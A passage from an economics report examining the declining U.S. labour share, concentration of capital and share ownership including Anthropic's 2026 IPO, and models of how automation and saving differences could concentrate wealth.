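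Prakken's data end in the first quarter of 2026. Since then the published share has dropped from about 54 to 53.0 per cent. Taxes could explain that drop only if they had risen by about 1.6 per cent of the sector's output in half a year, or more than $400 billion at an annual rate. That seems implausible, so an updated version of Prakken's series would probably show some decline. The labour share is also not a sure sign of whether AI is replacing workers. As Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest, AI could replace many workers before the labour share moved much, and the share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

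### Where the money went

When labour's share of income falls, another share rises, but not necessarily that of profit. This is the main argument against alarm made by Trelysa Long, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. Rental income, much of which homeowners notionally pay themselves, grew by 92 per cent, and taxes on production and imports by 87 per cent. After-tax corporate profits grew by 113 per cent, but dividends and interest paid by private companies grew by only 52 per cent. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and their retained earnings rose by 168 per cent.

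These growth rates don't account for each category's initial size, so Ip's figures, which are shares of the same total, are more useful here. Between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, employees' share of gross domestic income fell 6.6 points, from 58 to 51.4 per cent, while corporate profits' share rose 4.7 points, from 7 to 11.7 per cent. The rise in profits' share was about seven-tenths as large as the fall in labour's. Taxes, rents and other items also matter, as Long says, but less than profits over this longer period.

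Households don't receive retained earnings as cash, but that doesn't do much to ease the worry about wealth concentration. Shareholders own the profits that a company keeps, and if the company invests them well, its shares become more valuable. Kaldor's model relied on this kind of saving. When companies retain more and pay out less, measured household income understates what owners gain.

The profit share is high, and the return on capital has risen as well. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, found that the rate of return in nonfinancial corporations was high by historical standards up to early 2026, and higher after the pandemic than before it. If companies were simply using more capital, the return should have fallen. Automation and market power can both raise it, so the finding isn't evidence for one over the other.

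Workers can earn more even as the labour share falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent faster than consumer prices while the labour share fell. In *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) mentions that mislabelled business income may distort the data, but accepts the decline for the sake of argument and asks what it means.

### Industries, firms and the business cycle

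The overall labour share can fall without any industry changing how it produces, if output moves from labour-intensive industries such as health care to industries that use more machinery. Richard Audoly and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested for this in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). They divided the economy into fourteen sectors and split the change in the payroll share, which leaves out benefits, into a part due to changes within sectors and a part due to output moving between them.

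The fall in the payroll share from 2019 to 2024 came entirely from falls within sectors, as it did in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012. The pandemic shifted activity between sectors, but the shift soon subsided and had almost no effect on the payroll share.

This rules out one explanation but leaves several others possible. Automation within an industry lowers that industry's labour share, and so do weaker bargaining power and higher profit margins. The superstar effect also counts as a change "within industries". In the earlier example of two firms that pay out 70 and 50 per cent of revenue as wages, the overall share fell because customers moved to the second firm. If both firms are retailers, the New York Fed's method records a fall within retail, even though neither retailer has changed the share of revenue it pays in wages.

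Audoly and colleagues also compared the latest decline with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the labour share typically jumped in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, it fell more steeply and hardly recovered. The post-pandemic cycle started like the pre-2000 ones, with a jump followed by a modest decline. By June 2026, the share was 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, and the late-expansion rise had not occurred. Audoly and colleagues see little evidence that this episode will turn out differently from earlier ones. Bernstein is more worried because the share has kept falling despite low unemployment, which should help workers push for higher pay.

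Both readings fit the data so far, but the New York Fed's decomposition stops in 2024. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve called the decline over the past year particularly steep.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the decline happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. Loukas Karabarbounis's review *Perspectives on the Labor Share* found that in 2022 the American labour share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (abstract quoted in Jayakumar 2026, *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*). ChatGPT was not released until November of that year. The upward shift in the return on capital also seems to have started around the pandemic.

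Older kinds of automation are a better candidate for the long decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of faster displacement after 1987 fits the timing, but it may partly reflect the rise in profit margins that Barkai's results suggest. Karabarbounis discusses changes in technology and in the markets for products, labour and capital. Barr lists similar causes: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Barr also says that changes in how the accounts assign income explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Economists do not yet agree on how much of the decline each cause explains.

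For the past year, some arithmetic helps. Bernstein uses an identity that holds approximately for small changes:

change in labour share = growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity

The prices here are those of what businesses produce, which can rise faster or more slowly than consumer prices. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent and labour costs per unit of output by 2.4 per cent, as Times of Oman reported, so hourly pay rose by about 4.5 per cent. The labour share fell by 1.6 per cent (a percentage change, equal to about 0.9 points), according to Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Prices must therefore have risen by about 4.0 per cent:

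4.5 − 4.0 − 2.1 = −1.6

Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent matches the average since 1947 but is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the 2007–2019 cycle. The rise in prices is more unusual, and if it had been 2 per cent with nothing else changed, the labour share would have gone up slightly. Bernstein attributes the inflation to war. If pay catches up with prices, part of the past year's fall in the labour share could reverse.

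An effect of AI could still be hidden in these numbers. Companies that expect to need fewer staff can refuse pay rises more easily, which would slow pay growth without changing productivity. "So-so" automation would also displace workers without raising productivity much. Scheid (2026) credits AI with at least part of the recent decline. National totals can't confirm that, because they don't show which firms had adopted AI.

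### Other countries

If technology caused the American decline, labour shares should also have fallen in other countries that use the same technology. Karabarbounis found continuing declines in other countries and in various industries. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), he and Brent Neiman had already found a downward trend in 42 of the 59 countries with long enough records. They attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods, such as computers, which led companies to replace labour with capital. That explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above one, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower estimates that Havranek and colleagues collected.

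The accounting problems in the American data also affect international comparisons. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), pointed out that many countries' statistics count self-employed people and a good deal of housing in the corporate sector, while American statistics exclude most of both. After matching the definitions, they found that the labour share was fairly stable in the major economies other than the United States. German and French companies can buy the same robots and software as American ones, so if their labour shares held up, American institutions, market structure or tax rules must explain part of the difference, or American companies must have used the technology differently.

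The most direct evidence on AI comes from Europe. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini compared regions using data since 2000, with patents as the measure of AI innovation. For each doubling of a region's AI innovation, the labour share fell by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent. They estimate that AI alone could reduce the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 per cent. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. Low-skilled workers' wages also fell, but a small rise in their employment partly offset the loss.

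That effect is small next to the American decline of about ten points. It may also be a poor guide to future effects, because most of the data are from before companies could buy systems that write software or answer customers. Patents show where people invent AI, but the jobs it replaces may be in another region.

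## Who owns the capital

In the hundred-person economy, the richest ten people own 80 per cent of the capital. This is close to the situation in the United States, where the richest tenth of households own 69 per cent of all wealth and 87 per cent of company shares. But profits reach households indirectly, and some don't reach them at all.

### From a company's profit to a household

Suppose a company has $120 left after wages, supplies and depreciation. It pays $20 in interest to banks and bondholders. The federal government taxes the remaining $100 at 21 per cent, which leaves $79 for shareholders. The company might pay out $30 of this as dividends, spend $25 buying back its own shares and keep $24 to invest.

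Shareholders receive dividends as cash. In a buyback, the shareholders who sell get cash, and the rest own a larger fraction of the company. Shareholders benefit from the retained $24 only through a higher share price, if the company invests it well.

Profit that goes to foreign shareholders doesn't raise any American household's income, so it doesn't add to inequality among Americans. Other shares belong to pension plans, and who gains from those depends on the type of plan. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), each worker has an account and keeps whatever the shares in it earn. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a set pension, so if the shares do well, the employer can pay in less, while pensioners usually get the same amount.

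Pension accounts spread profits more widely than other shareholdings do. The richest 0.1 per cent of households have only 1.2 per cent of the money in defined-contribution plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). They own about 24 per cent of the shares that households hold outside such plans.

Companies also pay some employees in shares. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) describes the economists Eric Zwick and Owen Zidar's argument that this makes the labour share look too low. If an engineer receives shares worth $100,000 and later sells them for $400,000, the tax rules may count much of the $300,000 gain as capital income, although the shares were payment for work. It is debatable how much of the gain is pay, because an engineer who is free to sell the shares but keeps them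 takes the same risk as any other investor.

### How unequal ownership is

The Federal Reserve estimates the distribution of household wealth every quarter in its Distributional Financial Accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 per cent held 32.5 per cent, the largest share since the series began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The table adds the Fed's figures for company shares, from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), and figures for private businesses, from Voronoi's *Top 1% of U.S. Households Own 53% of Private Business Assets*.

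| Households, ranked by wealth | All wealth (Q2 2026) | Shares and mutual funds (Q3 2025) | Private businesses (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 50.2% | 52.8% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

(Voronoi's text gives the 52.8 per cent as the share of the top 0.1 per cent, but its title and the other groups' shares only make sense if it belongs to the top 1 per cent.)

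The top 1 per cent consists of about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each, and its share of wealth was 22.5 per cent in 1990 (CT Mirror, 2026). The top 0.1 per cent holds 15 per cent of all wealth. In the third quarter of 2025 it owned $13.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), while the whole top 1 per cent owned $28.3 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent has grown by 68 per cent (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026).

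High share prices explain some of the rise in the top 1 per cent's share of wealth since 1990. Stocks made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). If share prices fell by 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the top 1 per cent's share of wealth would drop from 32.5 to about 31 per cent, still far above its 1990 level.

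Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. The wealth figure is probably too low. The Fed's four groups already produce a Gini of 0.75 if everyone within a group is equally rich, and the actual inequality within each group would raise it.

In the Fed's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, 44 per cent of families owned no stock, even through funds or retirement accounts, up from 42 per cent in 2022. Only 19 per cent owned shares directly (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). The median holding among these direct owners was $30,000, but a few very large portfolios raised the mean to $524,300.

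The same survey found that income inequality fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, as incomes rose a little for families near the bottom and fell for those near the top (Federal Reserve, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, 2026). The top 1 per cent's share of wealth was rising towards a record high at the time, so a rising wealth share is not good evidence that incomes are becoming less equal.

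### Why AI companies may have fewer owners

New companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, and Trammell points out that the gains from those years go mostly to founders, early employees and private investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell links this to intangible assets such as unpatented technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which may lose value if the company describes them in public. Small investors can't check such a company, so they'll pay less for its shares than a large fund that can. AI developers fit this description well. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* finds a similar trend in patents, with unlisted firms' share of the value of patented inventions, net of research costs, rising from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 38.9 per cent in 2015.

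Unequal access to investment in private companies seems to have noticeably increased wealth inequality. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that the share of early-stage financing that came from wealthy Americans tripled between 2004 and 2022. In their simulations, the extra returns on these investments account for 26 per cent of the growth in the top 0.5 per cent's wealth share since 2010. Most people could not have made such investments, because American securities rules generally let only wealthy individuals invest in private companies, according to a summary of the paper.

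The table shows that the richest tenth own slightly less of private businesses as a whole, which include dental practices and car dealerships, than of shares and mutual funds. Bricker, Moore and Volz (2025), in *Rates of return on private and public businesses*, found that listed companies have generally earned higher returns than private ones over the past thirty years. The argument that ownership of AI is narrow therefore rests on a small number of very successful start-ups.

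Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be even more unequal than ownership of other capital, partly because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market. But those companies can still have many owners, even when they are private. For instance, Microsoft is publicly listed and owns part of OpenAI, so Microsoft's shareholders have an indirect stake in OpenAI.

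### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, went public on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share. Amazon then owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The seven co-founders had about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the October filing. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares imply a total of about 13.3 billion, so the seven founders together owned roughly 13 per cent. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which means the investors who bought in it got only about 7 per cent of the company. (All of these percentages would change if Amazon converted its remaining notes into shares, which would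 raise its own stake to 23.6 per cent.)

Much of the growth in Anthropic's value came before ordinary investors could buy its shares. Amazon and Google had invested roughly $51 billion between them, including $10 billion that Google put in at the offer price, and their paper gain was about $260 billion. Anyone with an index fund had a small part of that gain through Amazon and Google. If American households owned all of both companies, in the same proportions as they own other shares, the gain would come to about $93,000 for each household in the top 1 per cent and $41 for each household in the bottom half.

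Control of Anthropic is much more concentrated than ownership. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. The founders' votes affect how Anthropic behaves but don't entitle them to half of its profits, so the relevant figure for the distribution of income and wealth is 13 per cent.

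The founders have also promised to give away most of their equity. If they do, their fortunes will shrink, but they can keep control because their votes come from the special share. The effect on other people's wealth depends on who receives the equity. A foundation that holds the shares and spends the income may help many people without making any of them owners.

### Profit that pays for the owner's work

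Many Americans with high incomes run their own businesses, and some of their profit is really pay. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, measured how much by linking tax data on 11 million pass-through firms to their owners. Profit fell by three-quarters after an owner died or retired, whereas most of it should have continued if it came from equipment or a brand. Smith and colleagues therefore treat three-quarters of pass-through profit as income from the owner's human capital, meaning skills, reputation and anything else that goes with the person. On this measure, the typical top earner lives mainly from human capital rather than financial capital.

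Microeconomic Insights' *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* describes owners' deaths and retirements as close to an experiment in which randomly chosen owners have to stop working. Retirement is the weaker test, since owners may retire because business is already declining. Premature death avoids most of that problem, although a sudden death can disrupt a firm that would have survived a planned handover.

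This is a serious objection to the claim that profits go to people who live off their wealth, but it applies less to the largest fortunes. The typical top earner is a doctor or a consultant with a successful firm, and a calculation about typical earners gives such people far more weight than a few billionaires with listed shares. The objection also doesn't settle how automation will affect owner-managers. AI could do the consultant's own work and reduce her income, as it might an employee's. If it replaces her junior staff instead, their wages may become her profit.

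### How much a higher capital share does by itself

Even if automation raises the capital share κ, the effect on top incomes is fairly small unless ownership changes too. Rearranging Meade's formula gives

change in top income share = (s − l) × change in κ

where s is the group's share of capital income and l its share of wages. Suppose the top 1 per cent receives 10 per cent of wages (an assumption for illustration) and κ rises from 40 to 50 per cent, about as much as the American labour share has fallen since 2000. If capital income follows the ownership of all wealth, s is 32.5 per cent and the group's income share rises by 2.3 percentage points, from 19.0 to 21.3 per cent. If the extra income follows the ownership of company shares instead, s is 50.2 per cent for that income and the rise is 4.0 points. Even if the top 1 per cent received every extra dollar of capital income, its share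 would rise by only 9 points.

Counting some profit as pay for the owners' work makes the effect smaller still. In the first case, the top 1 per cent starts with 19 per cent of all income, 13 points from capital and 6 from wages. If 4 of those 13 points are really pay, the capital share (κ) is 36 per cent, and the group receives 25 per cent of capital income (s) and about 16 per cent of labour income (l). A ten-point rise in κ then adds only 0.9 points to the group's income share. The reclassification doesn't change the group's current income, but less of that income depends on the capital share.

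*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports that when the profits from AI went to domestic instead of foreign shareholders, the Gini coefficient of income rose from 0.54 to about 0.60 and the top tenth's share of income rose from 44 to 47 per cent, but the top 1 per cent's share stayed at about 17 per cent. That can only happen if the top 1 per cent get about 17 per cent of the extra income. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own half of all company shares, so their share of income would almost certainly rise.

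The effect is modest because capital's share of income, κ, has moved by only a few percentage points in a decade. If machines eventually did all work and κ reached 100 per cent, each group's share of total income would equal its share of capital income. If capital income were distributed as wealth is today, the top 1 per cent would receive 32.5 per cent of all income. Trammell calculates that the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest national Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

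Trammell considers a Gini of 0.75 too low, because not all wealth would gain equally from automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City does not help build or run robots. Company shares would gain much more, and start-ups probably more still. Trammell suggests a Gini of perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

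## How saving and returns compound ownership

In calculating the Gini of 0.95, Trammell assumes that everyone saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return. If wealthy people save a larger fraction or earn higher returns, their share of capital can keep rising long after firms have finished automating.

### Where the ten owners end up

In the hundred-person economy, the richest ten own 80 per cent of the capital. Suppose they save 40 per cent of their income and the other ninety save 5 per cent. Before automation, the ten save 15.2 out of an income of 38, and the ninety save 3.1 out of 62. If all the capital is worth 500, the ten own 400, so their wealth grows by 3.8 per cent a year. The ninety own 100, and theirs grows by 3.1 per cent. The growth rates are close, despite the difference in saving, because the ten already own so much. After automation, the ten save 21.6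 and the ninety save 3.3, which raises the growth rates to 5.4 and 3.3 per cent.

The ten's share of the capital rises as long as they account for a larger share of saving than of capital, and settles when the two shares are equal. If s is their share of capital and y their share of income, that happens when

s = 0.40y ÷ [0.40y + 0.05(1 − y)], where y = 0.1(1 − κ) + κs

The expression for y is the formula for the top income share from the start of the report. Substituting it into the first equation gives

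- before automation (κ = 0.4): 0.14s² − 0.089s − 0.024 = 0, so s = 84.0 per cent
- after automation (κ = 0.5): 0.175s² − 0.1325s − 0.02 = 0, so s = 88.6 per cent
- if all income goes to capital (κ = 1): y = s, so s = 100 per cent

The ten's ownership share would have risen from 80 to 84.0 per cent without automation, and automation adds another 4.6 points. Their share of income, which rose from 38 to 45 per cent when firms automated, gradually reaches 49 per cent as their ownership grows. If capital keeps the same value relative to income, the first half of the rise in ownership from 80 to 88.6 per cent takes a little under twenty years.

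These results depend heavily on the saving rates. The table shows the ten's long-run share of capital under other assumptions.

| Saving rates of the ten and the ninety | κ = 40% | κ = 50% | κ = 70% | κ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 5% | 84.0% | 88.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 10% and 5% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 65.9% | 100% |
| The same rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | Stays at 80% |

When everyone saves at the same rate, the ten's share of wealth falls to 10 per cent however large the capital share is, provided some income still comes from wages. This is because everyone earns the same wage and saves the same amount out of it, and over time this new wealth far outweighs the old. If the ten earned 30 per cent of wages, their share would settle at 30 per cent. So a high capital share can't keep wealth concentrated unless wealthy people also save at a higher rate or earn higher returns.

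### Whether the rich save more

Two American studies are the usual evidence that the rich save more. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), found that households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of them. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016), found higher saving rates among the wealthy. Both studies had to work around gaps in the data. Dynan and colleagues estimated lifetime income because they couldn't observe it directly. Saez and Zucman followed groups, such as the richest 1 per cent, instead of individuals. When a founder's company takes off and she joins the richest 1 per cent, this method can count her fortune as saving by the group.

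Norway taxes wealth, so its tax records show what each household owns. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019) used these records for 2005 to 2015 to calculate each household's saving rate with and without capital gains. Without capital gains, the typical saving rate was about 7 per cent for nearly everyone with positive wealth. With capital gains, it rose from around zero for households with no wealth to 35 per cent for the richest 1 per cent. Wealthy Norwegians consumed about the same share of their ordinary income as other people did, but they spent almost none of the gains on their houses and shares. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding". In their example, two people each earn $100,000 and spend the same amount, but one also owns assets worth $1 million that gain 2 per cent. Counting that gain raises her saving rate from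 10 to 25 per cent.

The pattern was similar among people of the same age, income and past saving behaviour, and also appeared when the researchers left out housing. This doesn't show that becoming wealthy makes people save more. Norwegian households' wealth rose from about four to about seven times their income between 1995 and 2015, and saving by holding accounted for up to 80 per cent of that rise.

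Whether these gains give the rich a larger claim on the economy depends on why prices rose. If a company keeps its profits and buys machines with them, its shareholders own more capital, just as if they had received a dividend and reinvested it. If its shares go up only because interest rates have fallen, the top wealth share rises, but the shareholders still own the same fraction of the company and receive the same profits. The Norwegian figure of 35 per cent includes both kinds of gain, so it probably overstates how fast the rich acquire productive capital.

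American data show a gap in saving even when unrealised capital gains are excluded. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances to compare households' wealth with their lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to earnings is clearly higher only in the top one or two tenths of lifetime earners. Excluding unrealised capital gains narrows the gap, but the top tenth still has a higher ratio, and the ratio is flat across most of the distribution. Counting future Social Security benefits as wealth raises the ratio most for the bottom half.

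The ratio doesn't measure only saving, since a household may also be wealthy because of an inheritance. Still, the result fits the argument about automation fairly well, because that argument depends on a small group at the top accumulating wealth unusually fast, and much less on differences in saving among everyone else. The evidence doesn't establish whether the gap is closer to the first row of the table, where the ten's long-run share after automation is 88.6 per cent, or the second, where it is 40.0 per cent.

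### Whether larger fortunes earn more

Small differences in returns add up over a lifetime. A fortune of $1 million that earns 4 per cent a year grows to $3.2 million in thirty years if the owner takes nothing out. At 6 per cent it grows to $5.7 million.

Piketty's best-known evidence comes from American university endowments, where funds that started larger earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty's explanation, which Trammell accepts, is that a large fund can afford better managers and has access to more kinds of investment. The same seems to be true of people. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) found that richer Americans earn higher returns on housing, both on homes they live in and on homes they rent out. They also own businesses that sell for more relative to the businesses' earnings, and pay property tax at lower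 rates. The top 1 per cent receive 45.3 per cent of all capital gains, and including those gains raises their share of income from 18 to 21 per cent.

These findings overlap with the evidence on saving. Price gains on shares the owner hasn't sold count as saving in the Norwegian study and as part of the return here, so adding the two effects would count some of the same money twice.

Luck explains some of the differences in returns, but lasting differences are more important because lucky years alone won't keep the same people ahead for long. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2019) describe models in which each household has its own rate of return, which persists over time and, to some extent, from parents to children. These models reproduce the very large fortunes at the top of the wealth distribution quite closely. They can also help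 explain why some people stay poor, for instance because they borrow at high interest rates when cheaper loans are available. Moll and colleagues cite estimates from this research that about three-quarters of the variation in returns is luck and the rest reflects lasting differences between people.

### A model of fortunes that grow until their owners lose them

Moll and colleagues link automation to this process. In their model, automation raises the return on wealth, and the higher return makes the largest fortunes even larger.

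In the simple version, everyone earns the same return and starts with nothing except future wages. People save, and their wealth grows steadily until a random event wipes it out, after which they start again. The event could be a failed business, or a death with no heir to whom the owner wants to leave anything. Five quantities matter:

- r is the return on wealth.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future. If r equals ρ, they consume their whole income and their wealth stays constant.
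- p is the chance of losing the fortune in a given year.
- σ measures how much people dislike changes in their consumption over time. (It has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution, which economists also write as σ.)
- α (alpha) is the net capital share, meaning the capital share after subtracting depreciation.

If a person's wealth includes the present value of future wages, it grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ a year. For the economy as a whole, total capital K stays constant when the amount that people add equals the amount that they lose:

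[(r − ρ)/σ] × (K + w/r) = pK

Here w is total wages, so w/r is the present value of all future wages. The net capital share α is rK/(rK + w), which is the same as K/(K + w/r). Dividing both sides by K + w/r and multiplying by σ therefore gives

r − ρ = pσα

The left-hand side is the return gap, which is how far the return exceeds the rate at which fortunes would stay constant. Moll and colleagues set p to 4.5 per cent a year and σ to 2. With these values, a net capital share of 20 per cent implies a return gap of 1.8 percentage points, and a share of 30 per cent implies a gap of 2.7 points.

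The gap widens because people who have lost everything can rebuild only from wages. When capital is large relative to wages, those who still have fortunes must accumulate faster to replace what others lose, and they do so only if the return is higher. Automation increases firms' demand for capital relative to labour, which raises α and therefore the return. In standard models, p is zero, so nobody loses a fortune at random, the return always comes back to ρ, and workers eventually receive all the gains from automation. In a numerical example from Moll and colleagues, by contrast, automation permanently raises the return from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent. Output grows by 11 per cent, but average wages end up 1 per cent lower.

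A higher return also changes the distribution. Most people lose their fortunes before these get very large, but a few go for decades without a loss, and they populate the top. The faster fortunes grow relative to how often people lose them, the more wealth these few have. Economists describe this with a tail index, which in the model equals the growth rate of fortunes divided by the loss rate:

tail index = [(r − ρ)/σ] ÷ p = α

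If everyone earns the same wage, the richest fraction q of people receives q^(1 − tail index) of all income. The top 1 per cent therefore receive 12 per cent of income when the index is 0.54 and 20 per cent when it is 0.65.

The simple version understates how much wealth the richest households hold, with a tail index of only about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.7 in recent American data. Moll and colleagues therefore added economic growth and a second asset. In the extended version, 6.6 per cent of households can invest in risky business capital, while everyone else holds safe bonds. Some investors have a long run of good years and become extremely rich. The return gap also subtracts an allowance for growth, because a fortune has to grow faster than the economy to move up the distribution.

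Moll and colleagues set this version to match the American income distribution of 1980, with a tail index of 0.54. They then raised the gross capital share from 34.5 to 42.8 per cent, matching the rise in official data for nonfinancial corporations between 1980 and 2014. The return gap rose from 4.0 to 5.2 points and the tail index from 0.54 to 0.65. Most of the increase in the tail index came from faster accumulation, and the last 0.02 came from investors putting more of their money into risky capital. Moll and colleagues equate the increase to about 75 per cent of the measured rise in top income inequality in their introduction, and to roughly 70 per cent later in the paper.

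That percentage depends on the assumption that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share, though Moll and colleagues acknowledge that other causes contributed. In their model, higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital have the same effect at the top if they increase owners' after-tax share by the same amount. If automation caused half of the fall, it would explain roughly half as much of the rise in the tail index. The cause matters less for who ends up owning what, because the same mechanism operates whenever the capital share rises, whether through automation or monopoly power.

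Returns seem to have moved as the model predicts. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealthy investors' portfolios has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Yields on safe bonds fell over the same period, but this is consistent with the model because wealthy investors and the companies they own are net borrowers, so cheap credit raised their returns. However, some of the increase in the return gap comes from slower economic growth, which the model doesn't attribute to automation.

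The model has other gaps. It compares two economies that have fully adjusted, and it can't explain how quickly American top incomes actually grew between 1980 and 2012. Adding lasting differences in returns, of the kind described above, would make top incomes in the model rise faster. The model also leaves out changes in asset prices, which accounted for most of the growth in Norwegian wealth relative to income. Finally, it gives wealth and income the same tail index, meaning they are equally concentrated at the top, although in reality wealth is more concentrated than income.

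The model also doesn't allow for the rich saving a larger share of their income than others. If they do, automation moves income to people who save more, which increases the supply of capital and pushes returns back down. That would weaken the mechanism, though the rich could still pull ahead because they save more. In Jacobs's model, from *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share* (2025), the extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes machines cheaper to finance and leads firms to automate more. Realistic differences in saving rates then largely remove the need to assume that automation technology suddenly improved. Moll and colleagues and Jacobs disagree about whether automation raises or lowers the cost of capital, but both conclude that it makes the rich richer.

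### When automation outruns accumulation

Bond and Kremens (March 2026) show that capital can end up with all income even if the rich are no thriftier than everyone else. Households in their model differ only in how well they hold capital, and the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Above a certain speed, all income eventually goes to capital, while below it labour keeps a share. Korinek and Suh's thresholds for wage growth work in a similar way.

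Bond and Kremens estimate that automation in the United States is slower than their threshold, which would mean that the last column of the table does not describe the country's current path. The first three columns still apply, and in those the outcome depends on how much more the rich save. The estimate could quickly become outdated if AI speeds up automation.

### If nothing limits accumulation

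In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that accumulation used to correct itself because capital and labour were hard to substitute for each other, so when rich people accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose.

Full automation would remove this check. If robots can do everything that workers do, including building and running other robots, each additional robot is about as useful as the last. The return on capital therefore stops falling as capital accumulates, and everyone else has no wages to help them catch up. Any lasting difference in saving rates then makes fortunes diverge without limit. In the last column of the table, the ten end up owning everything even if they save only 10 per cent and the others save 5.

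Other forces that now break up or dilute old fortunes would weaken too. Young people today build up capital by saving from their wages, and new companies create fortunes that rival the old ones. Trammell and Patel expect both to fade once there are no wages and AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. Wealth would then come from one's parents, and a family that spent its fortune could practically never rebuild it. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring modern equipment to underused workers. Families could use trusts to stop their descendants from spending the money. American foundations have to pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

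How people invest would also matter. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run without going bust. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed this rule would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. So in Trammell and Patel's account, the eventual owners are those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit their heirs to doing the same.

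The argument is about the very long run, but the time it takes depends on the return. Suppose all income goes to capital, which earns 10 per cent a year. If the ten save 40 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 5 per cent, the ten need about 94 years to get from 80 to 99 per cent of the capital. If they save only 10 per cent, they need almost 650 years. At a return of 50 per cent, these times shrink to about 20 and 133 years. Far more things could interrupt the process over six centuries than over twenty years, including taxes, wars and heirs who spend heavily.

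### Objections to the long-run prediction

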